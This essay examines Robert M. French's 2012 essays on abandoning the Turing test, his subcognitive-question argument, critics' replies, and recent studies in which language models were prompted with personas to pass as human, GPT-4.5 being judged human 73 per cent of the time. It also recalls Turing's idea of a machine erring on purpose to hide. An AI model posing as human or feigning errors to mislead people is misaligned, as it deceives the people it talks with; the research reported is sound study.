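# Robert M. French's 2012 essays on moving beyond the Turing test

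## The Turing test and French's two essays of 2012

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and must say which is the human. If interrogators cannot reliably tell, the machine passes. In 2012, the year Turing would have turned 100, the cognitive scientist Robert M. French published two short essays about the test. In "Dusting Off the Turing Test", published in the journal *Science* in April, he suggested that huge records of human experience might let a machine pass after all. In December, however, French (2012) wrote in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future and that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) should stop trying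 to build one that could.

French took his doctorate with Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and joined the CNRS, France's national research organisation, as a research director in 2004, according to *Fiche de French Robert M*, his page at LEAD, his laboratory in Dijon. He had been criticising the Turing test since the late 1980s, so the hopefulness of his April essay was surprising.

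### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. Their answers are typed to hide their voices. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best policy was probably to tell the truth. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Most later writers leave out the part about men and women. In French's version, the interrogator has to tell a person from a computer.

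The interrogator may raise any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. In his imagined exchange, the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds before giving the wrong total, 105621 instead of 105721. Later in the paper, Turing explained that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

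Turing forecast that in about fifty years a machine would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of naming the right candidate after five minutes of questions. This is a fairly modest forecast, since tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. French considers a harder version, which he calls a no-holds-barred Turing test. In it, a skilled interrogator may ask anything at all, and the machine must reach indistinguishability, which means that even such interrogators cannot reliably tell it from a human.

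Turing admitted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and lose his game for that reason alone, and he called this objection very strong. He replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine did manage to play well. Failing the test therefore wouldn't show that a machine can't think, though passing would be strong evidence that it can.

### What French argued in 1990

French's complaint builds on that concession. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, French (1990) separated two claims in Turing's article. He accepted the philosophical claim, that any machine that passed the test would have to be intelligent, but rejected the pragmatic claim, that people would soon be able to build such a machine. He thought the failure of the pragmatic claim seriously weakened the philosophical one. If only a human could ever pass,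 the philosophical claim would still be true but of very little use.

He made the point with a parable. On a Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there, tired of trying to define flight, agree that a machine can fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test correctly rejects soap bubbles and snowballs, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses. It tests for flying as Nordic seagulls do it, and French thought the Turing test was similarly a test for thinking as humans do it.

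French argues that only humans would pass because of subcognition, the automatic, intuitive associations beneath conscious thought, which he says people build up by living in the world with a human body. A subcognitive question is one whose typical human answer depends on those associations rather than on stated knowledge. His first example comes from laboratory psychology, where people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". An interrogator could time volunteers on a list of words the day before the test, give both candidates the same list, and pick as the human whichever one came closer to the volunteers' average timings.

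French moved on to questions that look like ordinary conversation, because a critic may well object that split-second timings have nothing to do with intelligence. The interrogator asks for ratings of made-up names, from 0 (completely implausible) to 10 (completely plausible). For example, the interrogator asks how good "Flugblogs" is as a name for a Kellogg's breakfast cereal, for a new computer company, and for big air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water.

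Nobody has met the word before, and yet people have an opinion at once. On French's account the first syllable stirs up "flub", "thug", "ugly" and "ugh", the second stirs up "blob" and "bog", and each of these drags its own connotations along. For a cereal the result is lousy. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, gave his verdicts on the other two uses: ghastly for the computer company, pretty good for the bags. Small changes in sound or setting can reverse the judgement. "Flugly" shares a first syllable with "Flugblogs" but also calls up "cuddly", so it suits a child's teddy bear, and it would still be a terrible surname for a glamorous film star. (In 1990 "blog" did not yet mean an online diary. A poll taken now might be kinder to the computer company, which rather supports French's view that the answers belong to a particular culture.)

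To turn such opinions into a verdict, the interrogator puts fifty to a hundred of these questions to a sample of people beforehand and averages their answers. In an invented example, the averages for the three uses of "Flugblogs" are 2, 2 and 8. Candidate X answers 1, 3 and 7, missing the averages by a total of 3 points. Candidate Y answers 6, 5 and 5, missing by 10, so the interrogator concludes that X is the human. The list has to be long because the answers to only three questions could mislead by chance.

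A machine could defeat this procedure if it somehow had the average human ratings. Real people's answers vary around the average, so a machine that answered 2, 2 and 8 would match the averages exactly and seem more human than a real person. French replies that no programmer could load the averages in advance, because the interrogator can invent a virtually endless supply of new nonsense words. The test then depends on whether a machine could work out the typical human reaction to a question that nobody has asked before. In 1990 French thought that virtually the only way to do this was to have lived as people live.

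He also did not think that the organisers could rescue the test by banning subcognitive questions. Such questions work as well with ordinary words as with invented ones. People asked to rate dry leaves as hiding places, or banana splits as medicine, draw on the same store of associations, and no dictionary entry for "leaf" includes children burrowing into autumn piles. If the rules excluded everything of this kind, the interrogator could ask only factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. Questions that bear on intelligence, such as those about categories, analogies or jokes, are the same ones that expose the machine. French even thought that questioning could reveal physical differences. A person who was like everyone else except for having eyes on the knees would have unusual associations with crawling, long trousers and crowded corridors, and a patient interrogator would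 find them.

French thought it theoretically possible to build a machine that falls off bicycles and tastes strawberries, but he assumed that nobody would do so in the foreseeable future. He also held that any intelligent machine would need some subcognitive layer, though that layer could differ from the human one. Ten years later he was blunter, calling the chances of any machine passing the Turing test "virtually non-existent".

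The weak step is the claim that only lived experience can supply the associations. French supported it mainly by arguing that entering them by hand would be hopeless, which leaves open whether a machine could extract them from what people have said and written. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, claimed to do this with statistics from web pages. French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, replied that counting which words appear near each other misses how the things themselves are related. They added that a clever interrogator would try her questions on the program first and keep only those it got wrong. They doubted that such techniques would ever enable a disembodied computer to answer every question she could devise.

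By then, others had already urged AI researchers to abandon the test. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, called it a burden on the field that belonged in the history books. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, a chapter first published in 1996, complained that researchers who try to make machines imitate people are building "intellectual statues" when the world needs intellectual tools.

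### The April essay

French returned to the Turing test in an essay of April 2012. It began with a finger exercise that demonstrates a quirk of human anatomy, and asked whether a computer with no body could ever answer a question about it. French wrote that by 1995 most serious researchers had stopped talking about machines passing the test. He thought that enormous quantities of raw data of every kind, and better methods for collecting, organising and processing it, might now bring the test back. He asked whether a machine could use such data to pass an unrestricted Turing test, and whether a machine that passed in this way would necessarily be intelligent.

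To consider whether a machine could pass the test, French asked readers to suppose that somebody had recorded every word they had ever spoken, heard, written or read, along with every scene they had seen and every sound they had heard. He extended this to hundreds of thousands or millions of other people, and added that sensors for touch and smell might come later. Such recording had a partial precedent, because researchers had already fitted a home with cameras and microphones and recorded an infant there from birth to the age of three. The recordings ran to about 200,000 hours and covered 85 per cent of the child's waking experience. (Three years contain only some 26,000 hours, so the total must combine many devices running at once.) Finally, French asked readers to suppose that software existed to catalogue, analyse and cross-link all this material.

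French described two ways a machine could use this data, the second considerably more ambitious than the first. The first is to look answers up. Somebody has almost certainly tried the finger exercise and may have posted the result online, where a program that trawls the web would find it. The second is to build a network like a person's. French asked whether it was so far-fetched to think that, given a complete record of the sights and sounds that formed a person's subcognitive network, a machine might construct one similar enough to pass the Turing test.

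The building proposal is the interesting one because it addresses the weak step in French's 1990 argument. He still assumed that human answers come from human experience, but he now allowed that the experience might be second-hand. A machine with a network of this sort could react to "Flugblogs" roughly as people do, and for roughly the same reasons, without having met the word before. This position is very different from his reply to Turney eleven years earlier, although the April proposal also involves far richer material than counts of neighbouring words.

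French's suggestion has a gap, because a ceiling camera records what happened near a child but not what the child felt, and many of his favourite questions concern feelings inside the body. Touch sensors would narrow the gap but might not close it. French did not claim otherwise. He posed the suggestion as a question and asked readers to assume the software it depends on.

French thought the main engineering difficulty would be picking out and analysing the relevant part of the data in real time, as a brain does with slow, imprecise neurons and very little energy. He expected storing the data to be manageable. He answered the objection that a data-crunching computer could never think about its own thoughts by saying that its own processing could also become data for it, and that programs that monitor themselves already existed.

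French dealt much more briefly with his other question, whether such a machine would be intelligent. He wrote that nobody would deny that computer-simulated chess playing is chess playing, however the computer does it, and asked whether simulated intelligence is any different. He left the question open but clearly leaned towards no, and in 1990 he had already accepted that anything that passes the test is intelligent. The comparison persuades only those who already think that intelligence is like chess in this respect. A legal chess move is still a legal move when a computer makes it, but a sceptic will say that thinking is more like a storm, which gets nobody wet when it is simulated.

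### April against December

French was less guarded in an interview for a news story published on 12 April, the day before the essay's date of issue. He said, "Sure I think it's possible for a computer to pass the Turing test", but added that it would be hard (Choi, 2012). Eight months later he was "convinced no machine will pass a Turing Test", at least in the foreseeable future, and he wrote near the end of the December essay that the goal would probably never be reached.

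Most of the material is the same in both essays. Both discuss the recorded infant, the wearable recorders and the prospect of millions of stored lives. Both also include the finger exercise, which French quotes in the later essay from his April text. Both essays concern the no-holds-barred test, so he did not have an easier one in mind in April.

The two essays differ on how far the data would take a machine. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* grants that all those recordings, properly analysed, would let a computer answer questions about people's emotions and reactions that would have defeated it ten years before. But French now says that there will "forever" be unfair questions left over. In April he counted it in the machine's favour that somebody might have posted the answer to the finger exercise. In December he accepts this possibility but replies that thousands of other quirks, such as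 how long people take to multiply large numbers, would still expose the machine. He then repeats the conclusion of his 1990 paper almost word for word.

This argument applies to a machine that looks answers up, but not to one that builds a network. A computer that had reconstructed something like human associations from recorded lives would not need to find each quirk written down, and it might have a fair idea of how slowly people multiply, since it would have millions of recordings of them doing sums. French gives no reason in the December essay to think such a computer would fail. He refers to the April essay as a recent commentary and does not mention any change of mind.

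The two positions are nearly compatible. Something can be possible and still never happen, a distinction French had drawn in 1990 with his machine that falls off bicycles. His April argument is heavily conditional, and in the interview he says "possible" but warns of the difficulty. He can therefore be read consistently as holding that a machine could pass in principle, that in practice the day is too remote to plan for, and that the attempt is not worth making anyway. He had already raised the last point in the spring, when he told Choi that the fundamental goal was to have computers "that we can sit and talk to", about a Rimbaud poem or the Cleveland Indians' chances in the World Series, and wondered whether anybody needs such a computer to say that it has parents.

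The word "forever" does not fit this reading. If some questions will always expose any machine, then passing is impossible, not just unlikely, and French contradicted himself. But "not in the foreseeable future" and "probably never" are weaker and appear in the same short essay, so it seems fairer to take them as his considered view. Even then, the two essays disagree to some extent about the odds. In April French thought the new data made a pass look likely enough to revive the test, but in December he drew the opposite conclusion from much the same data. His advice to set the test aside can stand whichever estimate is right, since a computer may be well worth talking to even if it fools no one.

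## The finger question and whether a machine without a body could answer it

In French's finger exercise, you press your palms together with the fingers upright and each fingertip touching its counterpart. You fold down the two middle fingers until their middle knuckles meet, keeping the other fingertips in contact, and then try to part each remaining pair by an inch or so, one pair at a time. The thumbs, index fingers and little fingers separate easily, but the ring fingers stay together.

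Anatomists usually attribute this to the tendons. A single muscle in the forearm straightens all four fingers, and bands across the back of the hand link its tendons to each other, so a folded middle finger holds back the ring finger beside it. The index and little fingers are less restricted because each has an extra muscle. Few people know this, and nobody needs to know it to answer the question. In a Turing test, the interrogator types out the instructions and asks both candidates what happened. The human can try it and report the result, but a machine without hands has to get the answer some other way.

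French had already used this exercise and similar ones in 2000. One question asks whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like a cup of cold water on the head, a slap on the backside, a foot waking up after going to sleep, or a mouthful of cold soup. Everyone he asked chose the foot. In another test, the interrogator tells each candidate to put their nose against a mark on the screen, then flashes up letters, some of them in the human eye's blind spot, so reading every letter would identify a candidate as a machine.

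The Coca-Cola question depends on remembered sensations and "Flugblogs" depends on remembered words, but the finger question doesn't depend on memory. That makes it odd evidence for French's view that a machine can pass only if it has experienced the world as people have. A newly built robot with accurate copies of human hands would answer it correctly, while a person with both arms in plaster might not.

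### Fair and unfair questions

French agrees that the behaviour of ring fingers has nothing to do with intelligence. But in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* he rejects banning such questions to keep the test, partly because a ban goes against the spirit of Turing's proposal and partly because he thinks any attempt to separate fair questions from unfair ones is bound to fail. There are countless questions about other quirks, so he would rather "accept that machines will not be able to answer them and move on", which means giving up the test as a goal.

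The appeal to Turing's spirit is weaker than it looks. Turing ruled that the interrogator could not demand practical demonstrations, because he did not want to penalise a machine for lacking a human body. The finger exercise is a borderline case under that rule. It requires a demonstration, but the interrogator never sees it and receives only the candidate's words.

French gives no argument in his December essay that the sorting must fail. He gives one in his 1990 paper, where he says that questions about jokes, categories and analogies rely on the same unspoken associations as the trick questions. This is a good reason to doubt that a clear line exists, but the finger exercise illustrates it poorly. A rule against physical experiments would exclude both the exercise and the blind-spot test, but not the Coca-Cola question. A further rule against sensations would exclude that question, along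 with the smell of fresh bread and, before long, most of what people say about food, weather and poetry. French's case is strongest for these ordinary questions, because nobody could remove them without ruining the conversation.

Some of the quirks on French's list are not much of an obstacle either. He mentions the time people take to multiply large numbers, but a machine can wait before answering, as the respondent in Turing's imagined exchange seems to do. The finger question is also no longer a good test. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), French expected a reader to post the answer online if nobody had already done so. But he had printed it himself in 2000, and he printed it again in December 2012, so any machine with access to either paper can repeat it.

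### Working the answer out from a model of the body

Two readers objected that a machine would not even need to find the answer written down. Eugene Joseph ran North Side, a Montreal company that was making a video game with characters the player could talk to. In a letter to Communications of the ACM in March 2013, he argued that a credible artificial character has to relate to human perception, emotion and life experience, and that it was much too early to give up on this. He admitted that his characters were still far from passing the Turing test, but thought the company was making good progress. He also argued that a machine that tries to act human is endearing even when it fails, and he expected large benefits for entertainment, training and online shopping.

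French replied that the claim of progress was "delusional", or cynical, or a sign that Joseph did not understand how hard a carefully constructed Turing test would be. He repeated that a robot can interact meaningfully with people without being indistinguishable from them. He then suggested asking Jimmy, the company's robot, whether a human character called Ayame could put her little finger all the way up her nose. The reply was rather unfair, because French quoted the words about good progress but left out the admission just before them.

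In a post on Bot Colony (2013), the game's website, Joseph explained that his software could answer the nose question by moving a three-dimensional model of the finger into a model of the nostril and checking where the two collided. He complained that the question was ambiguous, since "all the way" might refer to the finger or to the nostril. He added that the method would extend to other body cavities if the models were detailed enough.

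Nicholas Ourusoff made a better objection the following month, in a letter in Communications of the ACM's *A Robot's Roots*. He pointed out that people don't know the answer to the finger question until they try it, and that a computer could try it too, using a model of the hand's anatomy and the laws of physics. A good enough model would show that every pair of fingers can be separated except the ring fingers. It might also explain why, which most people who do the exercise cannot. Ourusoff thought science rests on the assumption that any behaviour can be described computationally, so he did not think it unfair to test a computer on quirky facts about people.

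French had partly conceded this in 2000, when he wrote that a machine without human hands would need complete knowledge of the hand's muscles, including their positions and strengths, and a theory of how they move. In practice, a simulation gives the right answer only if somebody has included the relevant cause. Joseph's collision method would fail on the finger exercise if it compared shapes alone, because nothing about the shape of the ring fingers keeps them together. A game designer has no reason to model tendons, and without them the machine would report that all four pairs had separated. But a full working model of the body would cover many quirks at once, including some that nobody has yet noticed, which no list of facts could do.

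The machine would also have to use its simulated body competently. *HumanCLAW* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI models that process both images and text each steered a simulated human body towards a seat. They reached the seat in 726 attempts but failed to sit on it in 513 of them (71 per cent). In most of the failures, the model lowered the body where it was standing, with no seat underneath. A model that tracks the position of its pelvis this poorly would not reliably answer questions about its ring fingers.

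Ourusoff also pointed out that Turing never proposed his test as the way forward for AI research. Turing had suggested starting with abstract activities such as chess, or teaching a machine to understand and speak English as a parent teaches a child. Ourusoff is right, but his point helps French more than it hurts him, because researchers who stop aiming at the test, as French wants, would not be going against Turing's advice.

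### Turney's web searches

Twelve years before these letters, Peter Turney, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, had tried to answer French's questions without any model of the body. He used a program he had designed to recognise synonyms, on the principle that words with related meanings tend to appear near each other. It got 74 per cent of 80 synonym questions right on a standard English test, where foreign applicants to American colleges averaged 64.5 per cent.

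The program sent queries to AltaVista, a search engine that covered about 350 million English web pages. In its simpler form, the calculation is:

score = (pages where A appears within ten words of B) ÷ (pages containing B)

French had asked people to rate banana peels, radios and coconut shells as musical instruments, from 1 (terrible) to 10 (excellent). Turney searched for pages that mentioned each item and scored it by the share of those pages on which its name appeared near "musical instruments". Banana peels scored about 0.0003 (1 page out of 2,998), radios 0.0012 (1,253 out of about a million) and coconut shells 0.0027 (5 out of 1,880). Turney then set the lowest score to 1 and the highest to 10, and placed the third in proportion between them. This gave banana peels a 1, radios a 4 and coconut shells a 10. People in an informal survey agreed with that order.

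The other answers also looked plausible. "Flugly" scored 1 as a name for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film and 10 for a teddy bear. Among the smells, newly cut grass and fresh bread scored 10 and the ocean scored 7. Turney reported that French, in correspondence, seemed to accept that the answers were human-like.

Some of this was luck. If three fewer pages had mentioned coconut shells near musical instruments, radios would have ranked first. A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor both got 5, Turney's chosen default, only because the search found nothing either way. For "Flugly" he searched for any word beginning with "Flu", and the actress's rating came from a single page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board.

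To avoid fooling himself, Turney fixed the method for each question in advance and allowed himself only one attempt. But he chose the search terms himself, assuming that the machine could already reason as people do and lacked only their associations. He acknowledged that a proper survey would have been more persuasive. He claimed only to show what is possible in principle, and he agreed with French that the Turing test is too strong a test of intelligence.

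French and Labiouse tried the same program on new questions, and it did badly. They asked 26 undergraduates in Oregon to rate lawyers as horses, stones, sharks, slimeballs and so on. The students thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program ranked slimeballs last and rated computers, cats and telephones highly. It also rated twenty common first names as names for a father and for a mother, and the two sets were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. "John" got the highest rating for both. Pages that mention fathers usually mention mothers too, and the program had no other way to tell them apart.

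French and Labiouse thought more web pages would not fix this failure. Hardly anyone writes about banana splits as medicine, so the two terms will rarely appear together. People can still rate the idea because they remember getting ice cream after having their tonsils out, or a sundae to cheer them up after a disappointment. They have to find a situation that connects the two things, and counting neighbouring words does not do that.

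This criticism of Turney's program was fair, but it turned out to be a poor guide to what machines can learn from text. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, also learns largely from text, by practising how to continue it, yet nobody would expect a good one to recommend "John" as a name for a mother.

### Whether some question always remains

French and Labiouse also had an argument that does not depend on how crude the program was. Joseph, Ourusoff and Turney each take a question and describe a machine that could answer it. Even if they are right every time, French could still be right, because he only needs to claim that for any given machine there is some question that people answer normally and the machine does not. Similarly, every question in an exam may have some pupil who can answer it, even if no pupil can answer them all.

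To refute French, the critics need a single machine that can answer any question the interrogator thinks of. Ourusoff comes closest, since a full model of the body would handle a whole class of questions. Turney's program was also general in a sense, but French and Labiouse needed only a few new questions to make it fail.

French's own claim is harder to assess, because one version of it is too easy to satisfy. In the procedure that he and Labiouse describe, the interrogator tries her questions on the program beforehand and discards those it answers well. Almost anyone would fail a test designed around them in this way. If she asked her neighbour several thousand questions and then tested him on the fifty where his answers were furthest from the average, he would probably look less human than a machine she had not practised on. Nobody would conclude that he had never lived a human life.

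The claim is interesting only if nearly all people answer the remaining questions alike, so that this sort of selection would not catch a real person, and if the interrogator can find such questions with reasonable effort. One could test this by freezing a machine and having skilled interrogators who have never used it write new questions. A fresh sample of people would also answer them, so that the machine's errors could be compared with those of individuals. If the machine stayed within the ordinary human range on many such lists, the critics would have a strong case. If interrogators kept catching it, and caught its successors just as easily, French would have a strong case, although no number of trials could establish that this would continue "forever", as he claims.

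If machines fail because they have no bodies, as French argues, their errors should be concentrated in questions about sensation and movement.

### What language models know about bodies

Psychologists have tested something close to this prediction, using ratings much like French's. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared four language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the rating scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct connection with the senses. Six concerned perception, such as how far people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movement, such as how far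 they experience a flower through actions of the torso.

The researchers measured how well one person's ratings agreed with another's, then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less well than that. Four models and seven non-sensory scales gave 28 comparisons, and in 16 of them there was no sign that the model agreed less well. As French would expect, the share was smaller for perception (4 out of 24) and movement (2 out of 20).

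But GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, had all six of the successes on perception and movement, succeeding on four of the six perception scales and two of the five movement scales. It also succeeded on all seven non-sensory scales. Even without a body, it agreed with individual people about touch, vision and actions of the hand and arm better than they agreed with each other. This standard is a little lenient, because individual people have odd opinions that a model giving typical answers avoids. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely connected with vision. This suggests that the images helped, although the two models differed in other ways too.

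These models are now old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales covering things like colour, taste, touch, movement and emotion. Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people.

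The results were very different when the models had to produce associations. Given an abstract word such as "art", a person might offer a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers asked the models for four associations for each of 293 abstract nouns and sorted the answers into categories such as sensation and movement, emotion, and verbal association. They compared the categories that models and people used for each word. The best correlation was 0.37, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. The models offered more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were not reliably better. A second experiment with different words gave similar results.

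The figure of 0.97 compares group averages, and a single person would match the average less closely, so the gap exaggerates how easily an interrogator could pick out the machine. The words were also abstract, unlike "finger" or "nose". Even so, the result suggests that French's interrogator has been using the wrong kind of question. The models are good at ratings from 1 to 10, so she would do better to name a word and ask what comes to mind.

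Training can narrow the gap in ratings without giving the machine a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of how people experience words through their senses and movements. On English words, the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. But when the researchers trained it on questions and answers about the senses instead, its ratings hardly improved. The model learned a good deal about bodily experience secondhand, as Turney would have hoped, but what it learned from one form of question did not carry over well to another, and an interrogator can change the form at any time.

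Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would give French's own lists to a current language model and a new sample of people. It would cost little to run. The interrogator would have to leave out the finger exercise, because the answer has been in print since 2000, but if she could find a bodily quirk that nobody has written about, she could use that instead.

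## Whether machines have since passed the Turing test

In December 2012, French forecast that no machine would pass the Turing test in the foreseeable future. Whether he was right depends a good deal on which test he meant. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, he was thinking of the no-holds-barred test, with a skilled interrogator. Turing's own forecast was about an average interrogator with five minutes to ask questions, and language models now do better against such people than Turing predicted.

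In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman became the first machine after his forecast to make headlines for supposedly passing the test. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, which excused its shaky English and gaps in its knowledge. Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick, who ran the tests at the Royal Society in London, described them in *Human or Machine?*, a letter in Communications of the ACM. Thirty judges each questioned five hidden pairs of one human and one machine, spending five minutes on each pair. Ten of the thirty failed to identify Goostman as the machine.

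The organisers declared a pass because Turing had forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, points out that Turing was predicting how machines would perform around the year 2000, not setting a pass mark. Two out of three judges identified Goostman as a machine, so the event gave French little reason to revise his forecast.

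Language models did better in an online game that *Who are you?* describes, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model posing as one. Players facing a model recognised it only 60 per cent of the time. However, they saw one partner at a time and had to compare it with a general idea of how people talk. Turing's interrogator compares the machine with a real person, which ought to make the test harder for the machine to pass.

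### Three-party tests with language models

The best evidence against French comes from an experiment at the University of California San Diego, with results released in March 2025 and published in a journal in May 2026. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator messaged a human and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human and why. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that their speed would not give the machine away.

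The two main models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games the researchers gave the model only practical information, such as recent news, and the instruction to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human. In others they added a persona prompt, an instruction to pretend to be a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without the persona prompt, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA was a check on the interrogators. If they could not pick out the human even against ELIZA, a language model's success in fooling them half the time would have shown only that they were guessing.

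The researchers measured each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. The five-minute tests consisted of 1,023 games.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
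| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human clearly more often than the real humans were, in both groups. The Prolific participants also picked LLaMa with the persona more often than the real humans, while the undergraduates picked the two roughly equally often. Without the persona, the undergraduates picked their fellow students clearly more often than either model, but the Prolific participants could not reliably tell either model from a human. The interrogators usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, so they were not simply guessing.

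The median conversation in the five-minute test ran to only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to talk for a full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent. The extra time helped participants a little against ELIZA but did not enable them to identify the language models.

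Because interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, an interrogator who always reversed her first answer would have been right equally often. Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was therefore distinguishable from a human, because it seemed too human. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also vary in how human they seem, so interrogators might well favour one person over another. This is reasonable, but reversing answers would still work against GPT-4.5 until somebody toned down its persona. The participants had no chance to discover this, because the researchers did not tell them after each round whether they had been right. Reversing answers would also help much less against GPT-5 or LLaMa, whose win rates were closer to 50 per cent.

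### Why GPT-4-Turbo failed a similar test

A few months before the San Diego results appeared, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) reported nearly the opposite result in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They had 37 interrogators at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand each question a human and GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and all but one identified the machine.

The researchers also ran Turing's original game, which hardly anyone does. Another 37 interrogators tried to tell a woman from a man pretending to be one, and only 16 (43 per cent) succeeded. On the researchers' reading of Turing, a machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than against the man. GPT-4-Turbo plainly failed by this standard. The models given personas in the San Diego tests would roughly have passed, since interrogators were right 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5, 41 per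 cent against GPT-5 and 44 per cent against LLaMa. The comparison is loose, because the man-and-woman game involved different people in another country.

Time probably does not explain the difference. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and thought the usual five minutes too short, but their games against the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, almost the same as the longer San Diego games. In their data, the length of a game also did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Expertise does not explain the difference either. They kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the machine game because Turing said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts about machines.

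The most likely remaining causes are the model and its instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and its prompt told it to write in formal language, keep to two sentences and seldom ask a question back. Formal language is rather conspicuous in a student chatting to a stranger. The prompt also told the model to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do on instruction alone. Unless the software slowed it down, its speed may have exposed it. GPT-4o without a persona also lost heavily in San Diego, so both experiments suggest that an older model with unhelpful instructions fails.

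Later results are also mixed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a small test in Finland in May 2026, with 36 participants. The judge sent each question to a human and the model, and tried to pick the human after each pair of answers. Speech seems to be harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue that shares its title with Shah and Warwick's letter, human judges were correct about 73 per cent of the time. This result matters less for French's forecast, which concerned typed conversation.

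### Friendly conversation and aggressive probing

The San Diego interrogators mostly chatted, making small talk about the other person's day, job or other personal details in 61 per cent of games and asking about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. A game could involve several of these. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" of this kind and "aggressive probing" to explain why people disagree about whether machines have passed.

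Rapaport associates friendly conversation with a credulous judge, an ordinary person who cannot tell the machine from a human or does not care to, and aggressive probing with an incredulous judge, an AI expert who runs a sophisticated experiment and can tell. He concludes that language models have passed with credulous judges but not with incredulous ones, and that there is no single Turing test and so no single answer.

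This fits French's forecast but cannot settle whether the forecast was right. Rapaport defines the incredulous judge partly as someone who can tell the machine from a human, so no machine could pass with such a judge. French's forecast depends on whether any judge can do this when facing the best machines without knowing in advance which candidate is which.

As evidence, Rapaport lists 18 things that he thinks an intelligent system should be able to do, such as making plans, revising its beliefs and caring about truth. He thinks language models lack many of these abilities, though he concedes that the list may soon be out of date. Some of his complaints are about how the models work internally, for example that they draw inferences without a separate reasoning module. Yet he also insists that a judge should go by the output alone, and an interrogator who exchanges typed messages cannot check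 either candidate for a reasoning module.

Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at spotting them. But knowing about chatbots is not the same as arriving with a list of carefully tested questions. The interrogators also mistook ELIZA for the human in nearly a quarter of the five-minute games, which a skilled interrogator would hardly ever do. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying people for correct verdicts, and letting them practise with feedback. Any of these would bring the experiment closer to the test French had in mind.

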